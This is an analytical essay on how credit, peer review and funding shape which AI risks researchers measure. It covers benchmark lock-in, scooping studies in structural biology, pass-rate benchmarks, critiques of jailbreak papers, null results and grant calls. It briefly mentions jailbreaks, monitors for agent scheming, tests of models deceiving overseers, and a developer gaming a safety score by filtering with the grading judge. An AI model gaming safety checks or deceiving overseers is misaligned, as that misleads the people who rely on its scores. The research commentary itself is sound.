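Fear of being scooped, when a rival publishes the same result first, can push researchers toward different measurements. Carmon and colleagues added a penalty to the model for researchers whose rivals succeed, to represent wasted work and disappointment. In the four-person example, a penalty equal to 4% of the project's importance is enough to make one person leave the easy measurement. For equally able researchers with no penalty, the best division of work can have up to twice the value of what they achieve when they choose for themselves. A well-chosen penalty guarantees that this ratio stays below one and a half.

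Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that the priority rule, which gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first, allocates effort especially well when later successes add little. That condition fits the structure of a molecule, which has to be found only once, but it fits tests of AI systems poorly. The trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, used models from mid-2025, and repeating it with today's models would answer a question that the original could not. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects more generally that Kitcher and Strevens's argument for the rule relies on findings holding up when others repeat them, while the rule discourages anyone from checking.

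Some measurements also need several people before they produce anything. Kitcher considered this case and found that ambitious scientists could all get stuck on one method, because one person switching could not make the other method worthwhile. His remedy was a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once. This fits laboratory trials, which need a whole team. A doctoral student who thinks such trials are neglected can't do much about it alone, but the head of an institute could.

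Bergstrom and colleagues add the option of staying out of a race. In their model, a scientist has to make a fixed investment to start on a big problem, and gives up other work for as long as the race lasts. A weaker team may therefore stay away if strong teams are already working on the problem. They also found that letting scientists publish partial results can slow down the full solution, because some will take the credit for the early stages and leave before the difficult ones. A virology quiz could be one such early stage, because researchers can publish it without going on to test whether the knowledge helps anyone in a laboratory.

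*How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) offers the strongest reason to doubt that competition leads to safe, crowded topics. In their model, each scientist chooses how risky a project to attempt, and riskier projects are more valuable if they succeed. Only the most valuable results win prizes, such as jobs. A scientist with a safe project will lose to someone whose riskier project succeeded, so competition makes even cautious people take risks. In a large community with prizes for a quarter of its members, everyone chooses projects with a 25% chance of success.

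The pressure is weaker for scientists who can ignore the contest, such as those with permanent posts. Suppose an elite journal has room for papers from a quarter of scientists, and a paper there is worth twice as much as one elsewhere. Half the scientists then try for it, with projects that have a 50% chance of success, and the rest choose projects that are certain to work. If an elite paper is worth five times as much, everyone tries for it, with a 25% chance of success.

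Whether this applies to AI risks depends on whether the people who award credit value difficult measurements more. If a hiring committee counts a laboratory trial and a benchmark as one paper each, a researcher has no career incentive to choose the trial, which is the riskier project.

None of these models should be trusted very far on its own. Kitcher assumes that chemists know how promising each method is and how many people are using it, which he admitted was an idealisation. On his project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behaviour. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens considered several ways the priority rule could leave far too many scientists on one research programme.

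### Races in structural biology

Some of the best evidence on competition for credit comes from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require scientists to deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive hides each deposit until about the time the paper is published, usually two to six months later.

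Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used this delay to find races, in which teams had deposited the same structure before a rival's version became public and so had finished the work independently. The team whose structure came out first won. Among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, they found 1,611 races, which involved about 5% of all projects. The outcomes were hard to predict from a team's experience or its university's prestige, and Hill and Stein adjusted for such differences in case the winning teams were simply better.

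Scooped projects were only 2.6% less likely to be published, and scooped papers received 21% fewer citations. The scooped paper still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations, which is much closer to Kleinberg and Oren's equal sharing than to winner-takes-all. Most of the citation gap arose because the winning paper tended to appear in a better journal. Among papers in the same journal, the difference was about 4%.

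The effects on careers were more lasting. Citations to a scooped scientist's later work were 20% lower on average, and 34% lower for novices. Reputation also affected each laboratory's share of the citations. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65%, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%.

Scientists choose projects based on what they expect to happen, and structural biologists were far too pessimistic about being scooped. The 822 surveyed by Hill and Stein put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when it was really about 3%. They also expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than its rival. In the model by Carmon and colleagues, exaggerated fears like these would drive researchers away from crowded projects and so help spread them out.

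Fear may also make them hurry. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The promising structures were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, based on the archive's objective scores for how well a structure fits the experimental data.

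Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why the structures of promising proteins were of poorer quality. Hill and Stein compared other teams with structural genomics groups, which were publicly funded to deposit a wide variety of structures. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appeared in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Promising proteins should have been as hard for these groups to work with as for other teams, but the link between promise and poor quality was weaker for them. In a separate experiment, researchers from several fields considered hypothetical projects, and those told that a project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer checks.

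Later teams repaired most of the poor structures, but usually had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion under a broader range of assumptions.

The structural genomics groups cared less about publication and deliberately worked on a broad range of proteins, much as a government institute might test AI models for a broad range of risks. But their funders had also told them to seek variety, so we can't tell how much of that breadth came from the weaker pressure to publish.

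Researchers who measure AI risks may race each other less than structural biologists do. A protein has one correct structure, whereas two teams that study whether chatbots help novices will probably design different studies. In the survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never shared findings before a journal published them, while AI researchers often post preprints. Rivals who see a preprint early can avoid spending a year on the same study, but they can also see which subjects are popular.

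### How a benchmark becomes the default

Researchers don't have to divide a fixed supply of citations, because an author who cites one benchmark can cite five more. They therefore face much less pressure to leave a crowded topic, and they have a reason to use the same measurements as everyone else.

Suppose a team has a new way to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests. Readers will want to know whether it works better than the ten earlier methods. If the earlier teams all reported scores on the same benchmark, the new team can copy those scores from their papers and test only its own method. It might prefer a newer benchmark that is closer to the real danger, but then it would have to get all ten old methods running, test them, and persuade reviewers that the newer benchmark is good. So it uses the old one and cites it. The next team then has eleven scores to compare with and even less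 reason to switch.

Researchers can keep using an old benchmark without believing it is the best measure of the risk. It may have come first, or had code that was easy to run. The choice can matter a great deal, because a model that does well on one safety benchmark may do badly on another, as Li and colleagues found for AI agents. If one of their benchmarks became the standard test of "agent safety", developers would learn which models did well on it but might know little about how those models did on the others.

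*A theory of citations* (Olszewski, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion for whole topics. In its model, researchers try to maximise citations, so they put too much effort into popular subjects. Olszewski argues that the waste is likely to be greater in fields where people are about equally good at every topic. Where talent is specialised, an expert on an unpopular subject does better by staying with it. Much of the work on language models looks unspecialised in this sense, since anyone who can run one public benchmark can usually run another. A virologist who designs laboratory trials has fewer alternatives, which may protect that work a little, but there are fewer such people.

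A benchmark can also narrow what researchers look for. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that benchmark authors must label every question in advance, so they can test only for problems they already know how to measure. They also often build the questions around the failures of older models. A new kind of misuse won't appear in the scores until somebody has noticed it some other way.

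The least documented part of this argument is how concentrated the use of safety benchmarks has become. Measuring this would require counting the papers and system cards that report a score on each benchmark, then calculating what share the most popular few account for. The two large conference counts do not record which benchmarks the papers used. Citations are a poor substitute, because authors often cite benchmarks they never run. The number of benchmarks is also a poor guide, because dozens exist for AI agents but most researchers could still be using the same three.

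The developers of Beam and gpt-oss both tested their models on virology questions from SecureBio, though they used different sets. This suggests that SecureBio's questions have become a common choice. But leading models can saturate a quiz within months, as METR notes, and researchers then have to agree on another. Fast progress in AI may therefore displace standard tests that would last for decades in a slower field.

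### Citations to safety papers and company papers

AI safety research as a whole seems to be well cited. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers about 30,000 articles published from 2017 to 2022. The average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average article across all of AI. A researcher who cared only about citations had no obvious reason to avoid the field.

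Some of that gap may exist because the number of safety articles rose by 315% over the period, so there were more and more papers that might cite the earlier ones. A few famous papers can also raise the average, hiding large differences between papers. ETO's definition of safety is broad as well, and includes work on biased algorithms and on explaining what models do. The figure of 33 is therefore weak evidence about whether a researcher gets more citations for a benchmark than for a laboratory trial, which is the comparison that matters most here.

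The citations also go disproportionately to a few companies. Strauss and colleagues compared papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, dated from January 2020 to March 2025 and written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They divided credit for each paper and its citations among the authors' institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half.

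| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind alone | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI alone | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Stanford alone | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |

The companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. These totals cover all research on generative AI. Strauss and colleagues report that, for safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

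The true gap is probably larger. The totals leave out about 13,000 citations to one OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, because of missing data. The team also did not collect papers from Meta's website by hand. But the comparison includes only six universities, so it can't show what share of all citations the companies receive.

Heavy citation gives companies influence over what gets measured, even if they are cited for reasons that have little to do with setting an agenda. Researchers who use a company's model usually cite the paper that introduced it. Companies also have more computing power than any university, and may publish only their most impressive work. A doctoral student who wants readers has good reason to build on a test that a leading company has already used, since other researchers know it and the company may report new scores with its next model.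 If a company's researchers pay little attention to a risk, they won't have a well-known paper on it for the student to build on.

### Evidence against this account

The tracker team found that work on dangerous capabilities and scheming had grown from almost nothing, and AI safety as a whole also grew steeply. This growth is hard to explain if researchers simply follow citations, because almost nobody is there to cite work on a new topic at first.

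Kleinberg and Oren's model can account for the growth of a neglected topic. As a field grows, each researcher's share of the credit on popular topics shrinks, so some move to neglected ones. A topic can also grow because it has become easier. Researchers could do little to test whether AI models deceive their overseers until there were models capable of it, which raised p, the probability of success in Kleinberg and Oren's model. Or a company may publish a striking result that makes a topic fashionable, in which case citations would explain the growth.

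Timing could help separate these possibilities. If most of a topic's growth came after a much-cited paper, or after funders began to pay for the work, credit remains a plausible cause. If the topic grew while its papers attracted few citations and its authors struggled to find jobs, those authors must have had other motives, such as concern about the risk. A topic's first papers are the best place to look, because the topic was not yet popular when they were written.

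Another test is whether academics change which risks they measure, or how they measure them, once they get a permanent post. Gross and Bergstrom's model implies that people who must compete for jobs will behave differently from people who can opt out, so if credit shapes these choices, they should shift. The shift need not be towards harder work, because in that model security allows people to play safe. If academics went on studying the same risks in the same way after that, credit would look much less important than the models imply.

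## What conferences and journals accept

Researchers earn credit mainly for accepted papers, so anyone planning a measurement has to think about reviewers as well as the risk. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether chatbots respond badly to teenagers who mention self-harm. She could write a few hundred messages like those a teenager might send, run them through ten models and have another model mark the replies, which might take a month or two. Or she could recruit teenagers, with their parents' consent, and have clinicians read their conversations with chatbots, but this would require ethics approval, money for the clinicians and perhaps a year.

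The first study is also easier to publish. It gives every model a score, and other researchers can download the messages and test their own models. If nobody has built a benchmark on the subject, the paper is clearly new. The second study might reveal more about the risk, but it would probably have only a few dozen participants, and companies might have replaced the models by the time she finished.

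### The review calendar

NeurIPS set a deadline of 6 May for full papers for its 2026 conference and a decision date of 24 September, 141 days later. Authors present their accepted papers in December. Four new leading models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. At that rate, about ten would come out while a paper was under review.

The delay hurts studies with human participants more than benchmarks, which are easy to rerun. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions around August 2025. If they had submitted the trial to NeurIPS at the next deadline after posting their preprint, they would have received a decision 13 months after the last session.

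Preprints let readers see results early, but researchers still have to wait for most of the credit. Some other routes are quicker. One workshop, *AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026*, took submissions until 29 August and promised decisions by 29 September. However, it is non-archival, so its papers do not enter the permanent proceedings, and hiring committees usually give such papers less weight. Some journals review papers all year round, and NeurIPS (2026) invited researchers to present 88 journal papers at the conference as well.

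Results also become harder to check over time. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that companies often update their models without announcing it. A reviewer who repeats an April experiment in June may be testing a different system.

### Evidence in accepted papers

Silva and Oduro had their model record the methods and evidence described in each abstract. One paper could count under several headings.

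| Method or evidence | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics, such as benchmark scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from systems already in public use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Formal audits of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

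About 24 safety papers and 440 ethics papers studied people, about 17 and 200 drew on deployed systems, and about 9 and 210 carried out an audit.

Part of the gap comes from the subject matter. Interpretability accounts for more than a third of the safety papers, and studying the inside of a model may not require participants. But even if none of the 24 human studies were about interpretability, they would make up only 1.7% of the other safety papers. The figures may also miss some work with people, because authors often leave small checks out of their abstracts, and Silva and Oduro used a separate label for papers in which people rate a model's answers.

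The figures can't show whether conferences prefer automated evidence, because they cover only accepted papers. If about 1% of submitted safety papers were human studies, researchers had made the choice before review, but if 5% were, reviewers must have rejected human studies much more often than other papers. The ethics papers also don't show whether machine-learning and language conferences welcome human studies. About two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at those conferences, but the three ethics conferences published about 1,450, so all 440 human studies could have appeared at the ethics conferences.

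The two explanations also overlap, because a student who expects reviewers to complain about a small sample will build a benchmark instead and never submit the study. NeurIPS may now have the data to separate the two explanations. In 2026 it asked authors in its evaluations track to choose one of eight contribution types, including one for user studies, red-teaming and other work on how people interact with AI. If it published the number of submissions and acceptances for each type, we could see how much of the selection happens in review. Reviewers of human studies must also check that the researchers had ethics approval and paid participants fairly. Both checks are reasonable, but they are extra hurdles that a purely automated benchmark avoids.

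### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A pass rate doesn't measure how likely a harm is or how bad it would be, which is how safety engineers define risk.

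Two models can both score 98% on a set of 100 tests when one fails by making two insulting jokes and the other by twice giving accurate advice on poisoning someone. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Even a scale from 1 to 5 is hard to use if nobody knows whether a 5 is twice as bad as a 4 or a thousand times as bad.

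A pass rate is also a poor guide to probability, because it depends on which requests the authors chose to include. Yu and colleagues suggest combining it with the share of real requests that concern each topic:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests on the topic

Yu and colleagues applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, using topic shares from a large collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of the benchmark's requests about self-harm, a topic that made up 0.05% of real requests. Its estimated exposure was therefore 0.022 × 0.0005, or about one harmful reply per 90,000 requests of all kinds. For hateful content, the refusal rate was 95.1% and the exposure about one in 15,000. The paper seems to have swapped two numbers for violence and sexual content, but in either order, the higher exposure is about one in 100. The refusal rates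 range only from 81% to 98%, while the exposures differ about a thousandfold.

This calculation assumes that a model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's, which may be harder, and it still leaves out severity. Yu and colleagues included severity in their own small benchmark on teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. OpenAI might fairly object that this measures its popularity, and a parent choosing a chatbot would care more about the failure rate, but a health ministry would care more about the burden.

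Like the student in the example, Yu and colleagues had a language model mark the replies. Its marks exactly matched an expert's in 77% of a sample of 30. Automatic marking makes large benchmarks affordable, but Rando and colleagues describe how it can mislead. Many automatic judges count any reply other than a refusal as harmful, even if the reply is useless. A developer could also build the same judge into a chatbot and block every reply the judge marks as unsafe. The chatbot would then get a perfect safety score, even if it still gave harmful replies that the judge missed.

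Most of the benchmarks also differ from ordinary use. Yu and colleagues found that 143 (68%) test one message and one reply at a time, whereas a troubled teenager might talk to a chatbot for weeks. They coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating their exact counts as rough, but small errors would not change the overall pattern.

### Harms that nobody put on the list

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a benchmark cannot reveal harms outside the set its makers chose. Automated red-teaming often finds more weaknesses than human red-teaming on standard benchmarks. Gaikwad disagrees with people who conclude from this that human testers are becoming unnecessary, because automated tools search a fixed list of harms more thoroughly without adding to it.

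Gaikwad compares this with cryptography around 1990, when specialists judged a system mainly by its mathematics. In 1993 the computer scientist Ross Anderson studied fraud at cash machines and found that criminals had exploited faulty equipment, careless installation and bank staff, and had hardly ever broken the mathematics. Gaikwad concludes that AI developers likewise need evaluators from other backgrounds, especially from outside the English-speaking countries that produce most benchmarks.

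The argument is true almost by definition for a fixed list. It is less obvious that only outsiders can extend the list, and the review by Yu and colleagues gives some evidence. They classified 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) as tests of well-understood risks. Another 33 test for new forms of expected risks, and 5 cover known problems that safety testers usually overlook. The remaining 2 benchmarks uncovered problems that nobody had anticipated. For one of them, researchers had language models write the tests and discovered new ways for models to fail. Automation can therefore find harms that nobody listed, if researchers design it to explore. Such discoveries may be rare because they are difficult, or because few researchers will risk months on an open-ended search that may yield nothing to publish.

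Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on a laptop. The main results cover 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave no unsafe replies in English but 35 to the 375 translated requests (9.3%). Gaikwad calculates that such a gap would occur by chance about 0.13% of the time if language made no difference. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the calculation treats the 375 translations as independent when they are the same 75 requests in five languages. A second model labelled the replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones.

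The larger problem is that the experiment started from an existing list of harms and changed only the language. It suggests that English tests miss some failures in other languages, but not that the list is missing a kind of harm. Testing that would require having local evaluators and an automated tool examine the same model, then counting the new kinds of harm each found. Gaikwad accepts that the argument would fail if an automated tool limited to an English-centred list found local harms as often as local people did.

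### Papers about attacks on safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreak papers suit the publication system well because many target models are free or cheap to use, an automatic judge can calculate a success rate, and researchers can try to beat earlier attacks. When a company fixes one weakness, researchers can write another paper about getting around the fix.

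In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Rando compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, a contest in which teams competed to label photographs slightly more accurately each year. He complains about papers that raise the success rate of attacks by 5% on a model everyone knows to be vulnerable. He thinks major conferences should instead want papers that break a system whose makers claim it is robust, or that study new kinds of system. As evidence that small improvements add little, he notes that researchers still test defences with one early attack rather than its slightly better successors. But they may keep using it partly to compare their scores with earlier papers, as they do with old benchmarks.

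In replies included in the essay, some researchers argued that even minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, but would rather newcomers worked on more promising problems. Others doubted that researchers can judge the importance of their own work and wanted reviewers to help. A third group pointed out that models have become harder to attack in practice. Rando replied that most of this progress comes from extra protections around closed systems, which outsiders cannot study properly, and that people have still bypassed all of them.

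An older complaint is that academic attacks do not resemble real ones. Many academic attacks use gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also examined some of the 9,000 web pages that had confused a security company's scam detector in July 2022. Most were unlike the detector's training data, and some of the others used decades-old tricks.

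Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against those attacks, only 3 gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by how many times the attacker has to query the model. In one contest, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last. The third-place team needed 608 queries but submitted first, so an attacker short of time might well prefer its approach.

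Apruzzese and colleagues admit they cannot prove the claim in their title, and they still consider the academic findings significant. Successful attackers may also never appear in a public database. The evidence predates the spread of chatbots, which people can attack with ordinary language, so the gap between researchers and criminals may now be smaller.

Critics of the genre disagree about what should replace it. Apruzzese and colleagues want more realism. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, want simpler problems, because they think researchers have spent a decade pursuing good scores with defences that later tests showed to be flawed. Rando and colleagues accept both approaches. They recommend that authors state whether a paper exposes a real security problem or advances scientific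 understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. A security paper can be useful without an exact definition of harm if the danger is clear, but a scientific paper needs a narrow problem with a precise measure of success.

*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests judging attacks by how useful they are for making models safer. Researchers rarely do this, and usually judge attacks by measures that matter to an attacker, such as success rate and cost. Under the suggested standard, an attack with a modest success rate could rank above one with the highest success rate yet.

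Reviewers do not seem hostile to these complaints. ICLR accepted Rando's essay, and ICML accepted a later version of the paper by Rando and colleagues under a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026). But accepting a criticism is easier than rejecting the papers it applies to, especially when each reports a higher score than the last.

### Null results

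A null result is a finding of no effect, such as when a test shows no sign of a dangerous behaviour in a model. If researchers leave such results unpublished, models can look more dangerous than they are. If 20 teams test a harmless model, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, on average one team will find a danger that does not exist. If only that team publishes, readers will see the false alarm but not the 19 null results.

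It is hard to know how often null results in AI evaluation go unpublished. A study that nobody wrote up leaves no public record, and NeurIPS releases the reviews of a rejected paper only if its authors agree. Some null results do get published, including a few from uplift studies.

There are also good reasons to be cautious about null results. Gaikwad's model gave no unsafe replies to 75 requests in English, but Gaikwad's method for calculating confidence intervals puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 5%. A weak test can miss a danger entirely. One harmful reply is enough to show that a model can fail, but a researcher who finds none has to persuade reviewers that the test would have caught a problem.

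NeurIPS (2026) renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track the Evaluations and Datasets track and invited studies of evaluation itself, including work that shows why an existing benchmark fails. Submissions do not have to introduce a new model or beat earlier results. NeurIPS (2026) accepts negative results if they offer new insight and rest on thorough experiments, and it tells reviewers to ask whether a negative result is "deep and carefully controlled". So if the student's benchmark found that chatbots treat teenagers well, she could submit it, though she would probably need more experiments than if it had found that they treat teenagers badly.

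The same rules favour public measurements. Researchers submitting a new benchmark must normally give reviewers the data and code, and must make both public before the final version of the paper appears. They may hold back some questions so that developers cannot train on them, but the public questions have to be the main contribution. NeurIPS allows restricted access only in exceptional cases, where the public good requires it and a large section of the public can apply for access. These requirements make results easier to check, but they would also make it hard to publish a benchmark like SecureBio's private virology quiz at NeurIPS.

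## Who pays for risk measurement

Someone has to pay for a measurement before reviewers can judge it. The student interested in chatbots and teenagers could build her benchmark mostly with her own time but would need a grant for the study with clinicians. The people who award grants therefore influence which studies exist. Governments can steer a whole field through funding, as the American government did with biodefence after the 2001 anthrax letters, and companies do so through the researchers they employ. Evaluators outside the companies get much of their money from philanthropies, government institutes and a fund that AI companies support.

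### From a grant call to a standard test

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents do difficult real-world tasks. It expected to give each project $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years, and it had awarded $25 million when it closed the call in July 2024.

Open Philanthropy wanted new benchmarks because experts disagreed about what agents would soon be able to do. Some thought agents would outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect. Existing benchmarks could not settle the disagreement, because most tested chatbots on self-contained questions or agents on games and simple web errands. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks realistic and hard enough that a high score would worry a sceptic and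 a low score would reassure someone who feared a catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy would fund only tests of what AI agents can do. It ruled out tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, tests of alignment, values, ethics or fairness, and randomised trials of how AI affects people's work. To get the funding, a team that wanted to measure bias in an agent that screens job applicants would have had to measure how well the agent screens them instead.

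Several of the grants paid for tests of skilled work. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* records $1,052,500 for tests of how much agents can speed up AI research. A Princeton team received $863,143 for a benchmark on the same subject, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*, and another Princeton team received $1,045,620 for one on software engineering. Open Philanthropy also gave $517,693 for a benchmark of data-science tasks. A high score on any of these benchmarks would not by itself show that someone could use the agent to cause harm. The benchmarks might even help developers build more capable agents by giving them a target. Open Philanthropy considered this objection and decided the benefits outweighed the risk.

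Other benchmarks from the same call soon became part of government testing. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) names two, LAB-Bench (the set of biology questions) and Cybench (a set of hacking puzzles, the hardest of which take people days). The British and American government institutes ran both on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released. Because the questions were already written, each new test cost far less than the first.

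The benchmarks soon became inadequate measures of danger. By early 2025, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Cybench did not directly test whether a model could discover the rare, previously unknown software flaws that elite attackers use. Open Philanthropy cited both facts as reasons for a second call.

Evaluation software can remain useful longer than the test questions it runs. The AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, and Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants to its second call to make their tasks compatible with it. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) used Inspect in *ABC-Bench* to test agents on biology tasks such as programming a laboratory robot. Their main expense for the human comparison was expert time. They paid biologists $200 for each finished task, or about $7,000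 for 175 hours of work. Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported scores on these tasks in 2025 system cards.

A company can now measure these skills in its next model without new experts or new software. A team studying a risk that no funder has chosen would have to pay for its own questions and human comparisons. Long after a grant has run out, it can therefore still affect which risks are cheapest to measure.

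### What recent calls pay for

In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy named four AI abilities of particular interest: doing AI research, mastering unfamiliar adversarial settings, undermining human oversight, and carrying out cyberattacks. Biological weapons were not on the list, but applicants could propose other abilities if they explained how each could lead to a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy also invited proposals on the science of evaluation and outsiders' access to models.

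AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences fund the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. Its calls for proposals on biosecurity and cybersecurity closed in January 2025. The fund asked for research on both the risks of AI in cybersecurity and protections against them.

The AI Security Institute funded a set of seed grants on a different subject, protecting the social systems and critical infrastructure that use AI. The table compares the money in these calls. The amounts for individual biosecurity and cybersecurity projects come from the listing site fundsforNGOs, and the 2025 range comes from Open Philanthropy. The table also includes a smaller call on the real-world effects of language models, which Coefficient Giving ran alongside the 2023 call for agent benchmarks.

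| Funder and subject | Size of each grant | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, agent benchmarks (closed 2024) | $0.3–3 million | $25 million |
| Open Philanthropy, real-world effects of language models (closed 2024) | – | $2 million |
| Open Philanthropy, capability evaluations (2025) | $0.2–5 million | – |
| AI Safety Fund, biosecurity (2025) | $350,000–600,000 | Part of the $5 million below |
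| AI Safety Fund, cybersecurity (2025) | $350,000–600,000 | Part of the $5 million below |
| AI Safety Fund, all four subjects: biosecurity, cybersecurity, agents and synthetic content (2025) | About $460,000 on average | More than $5 million for 11 grantees |
| AI Security Institute, social systems and infrastructure | Up to £200,000 | At most £4 million for 20 projects |

The size and length of a grant can determine the method as well as the subject. The AI Safety Fund limited its biosecurity and cybersecurity projects to one year. A virology quiz would fit those terms, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would have been too expensive and taken too long. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for that trial, but a team that relied on the public call would have had good reason to propose a quiz.

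Some funding for AI risks goes to protection rather than measurement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes projects that include monitors that watch agents for scheming and a system for detecting dangerous proteins, both of which are mainly protections. The fund also restricted its first round to deployed versions of models, according to the Forum's *AI Safety fund initiates first round of research grants*, so grantees could study a model only once people were using it.

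Open Philanthropy spent over twelve times as much on agent benchmarks as on its companion call for proposals on real-world effects. Some of the difference may come from costs, because a panel of forecasters is cheaper than a large set of agent tasks. The companion call may also have received few good proposals. The AI Security Institute seems to have had plenty, since it received more than 300 applications for its 20 grants and shortlisted 82, leaving 62 shortlisted teams without funding. Checking how many of those teams did the research anyway would be a good test of how much the grants mattered.

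In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, began to rely less on one of its open calls, the *Request for Proposals* on AI governance. The call closed on 25 January, and the organisation moved staff from it to finding neglected problems, though it expected its spending on AI governance to keep growing. This could lead to funding for research on risks that nobody has applied to study, but it also gives the funder's own judgement more weight.

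### The price of a new topic

A funder can name a neglected risk and still fail to attract researchers to it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to measure how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. Most NIH applicants propose their own subjects, but the agency also issues calls for proposals with money set aside for particular subjects. One stated purpose of these calls is to open up neglected fields.

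Myers compared the text of each call with the abstracts of each scientist's earlier papers. The software gave extra weight to rare terms that appeared in both, so a scientist who had published on an unusual virus would be rated a close match for a call that mentioned it. He did this for about 20 million pairs of scientists and calls, and recorded whether each scientist had applied. On average, a scientist applied to about one call in 1,800.

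He then estimated how much more likely scientists were to apply when a call was closer to their past work and when it offered more money, allowing for how many competitors they could expect. Dividing one effect by the other gives the increase in funding needed to draw a scientist a given distance from familiar work. To move one standard deviation away from past work, a scientist needed a fourfold rise in expected funding, which is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of getting it.

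One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and one about a standard deviation further away would be a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprinted the abstract of an earlier draft, which gave the price of such a move as an extra $1 million a year.

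The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that interest in a funding call falls steeply with distance from its topic. Being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times as much effect on interest as being at the 80th percentile.

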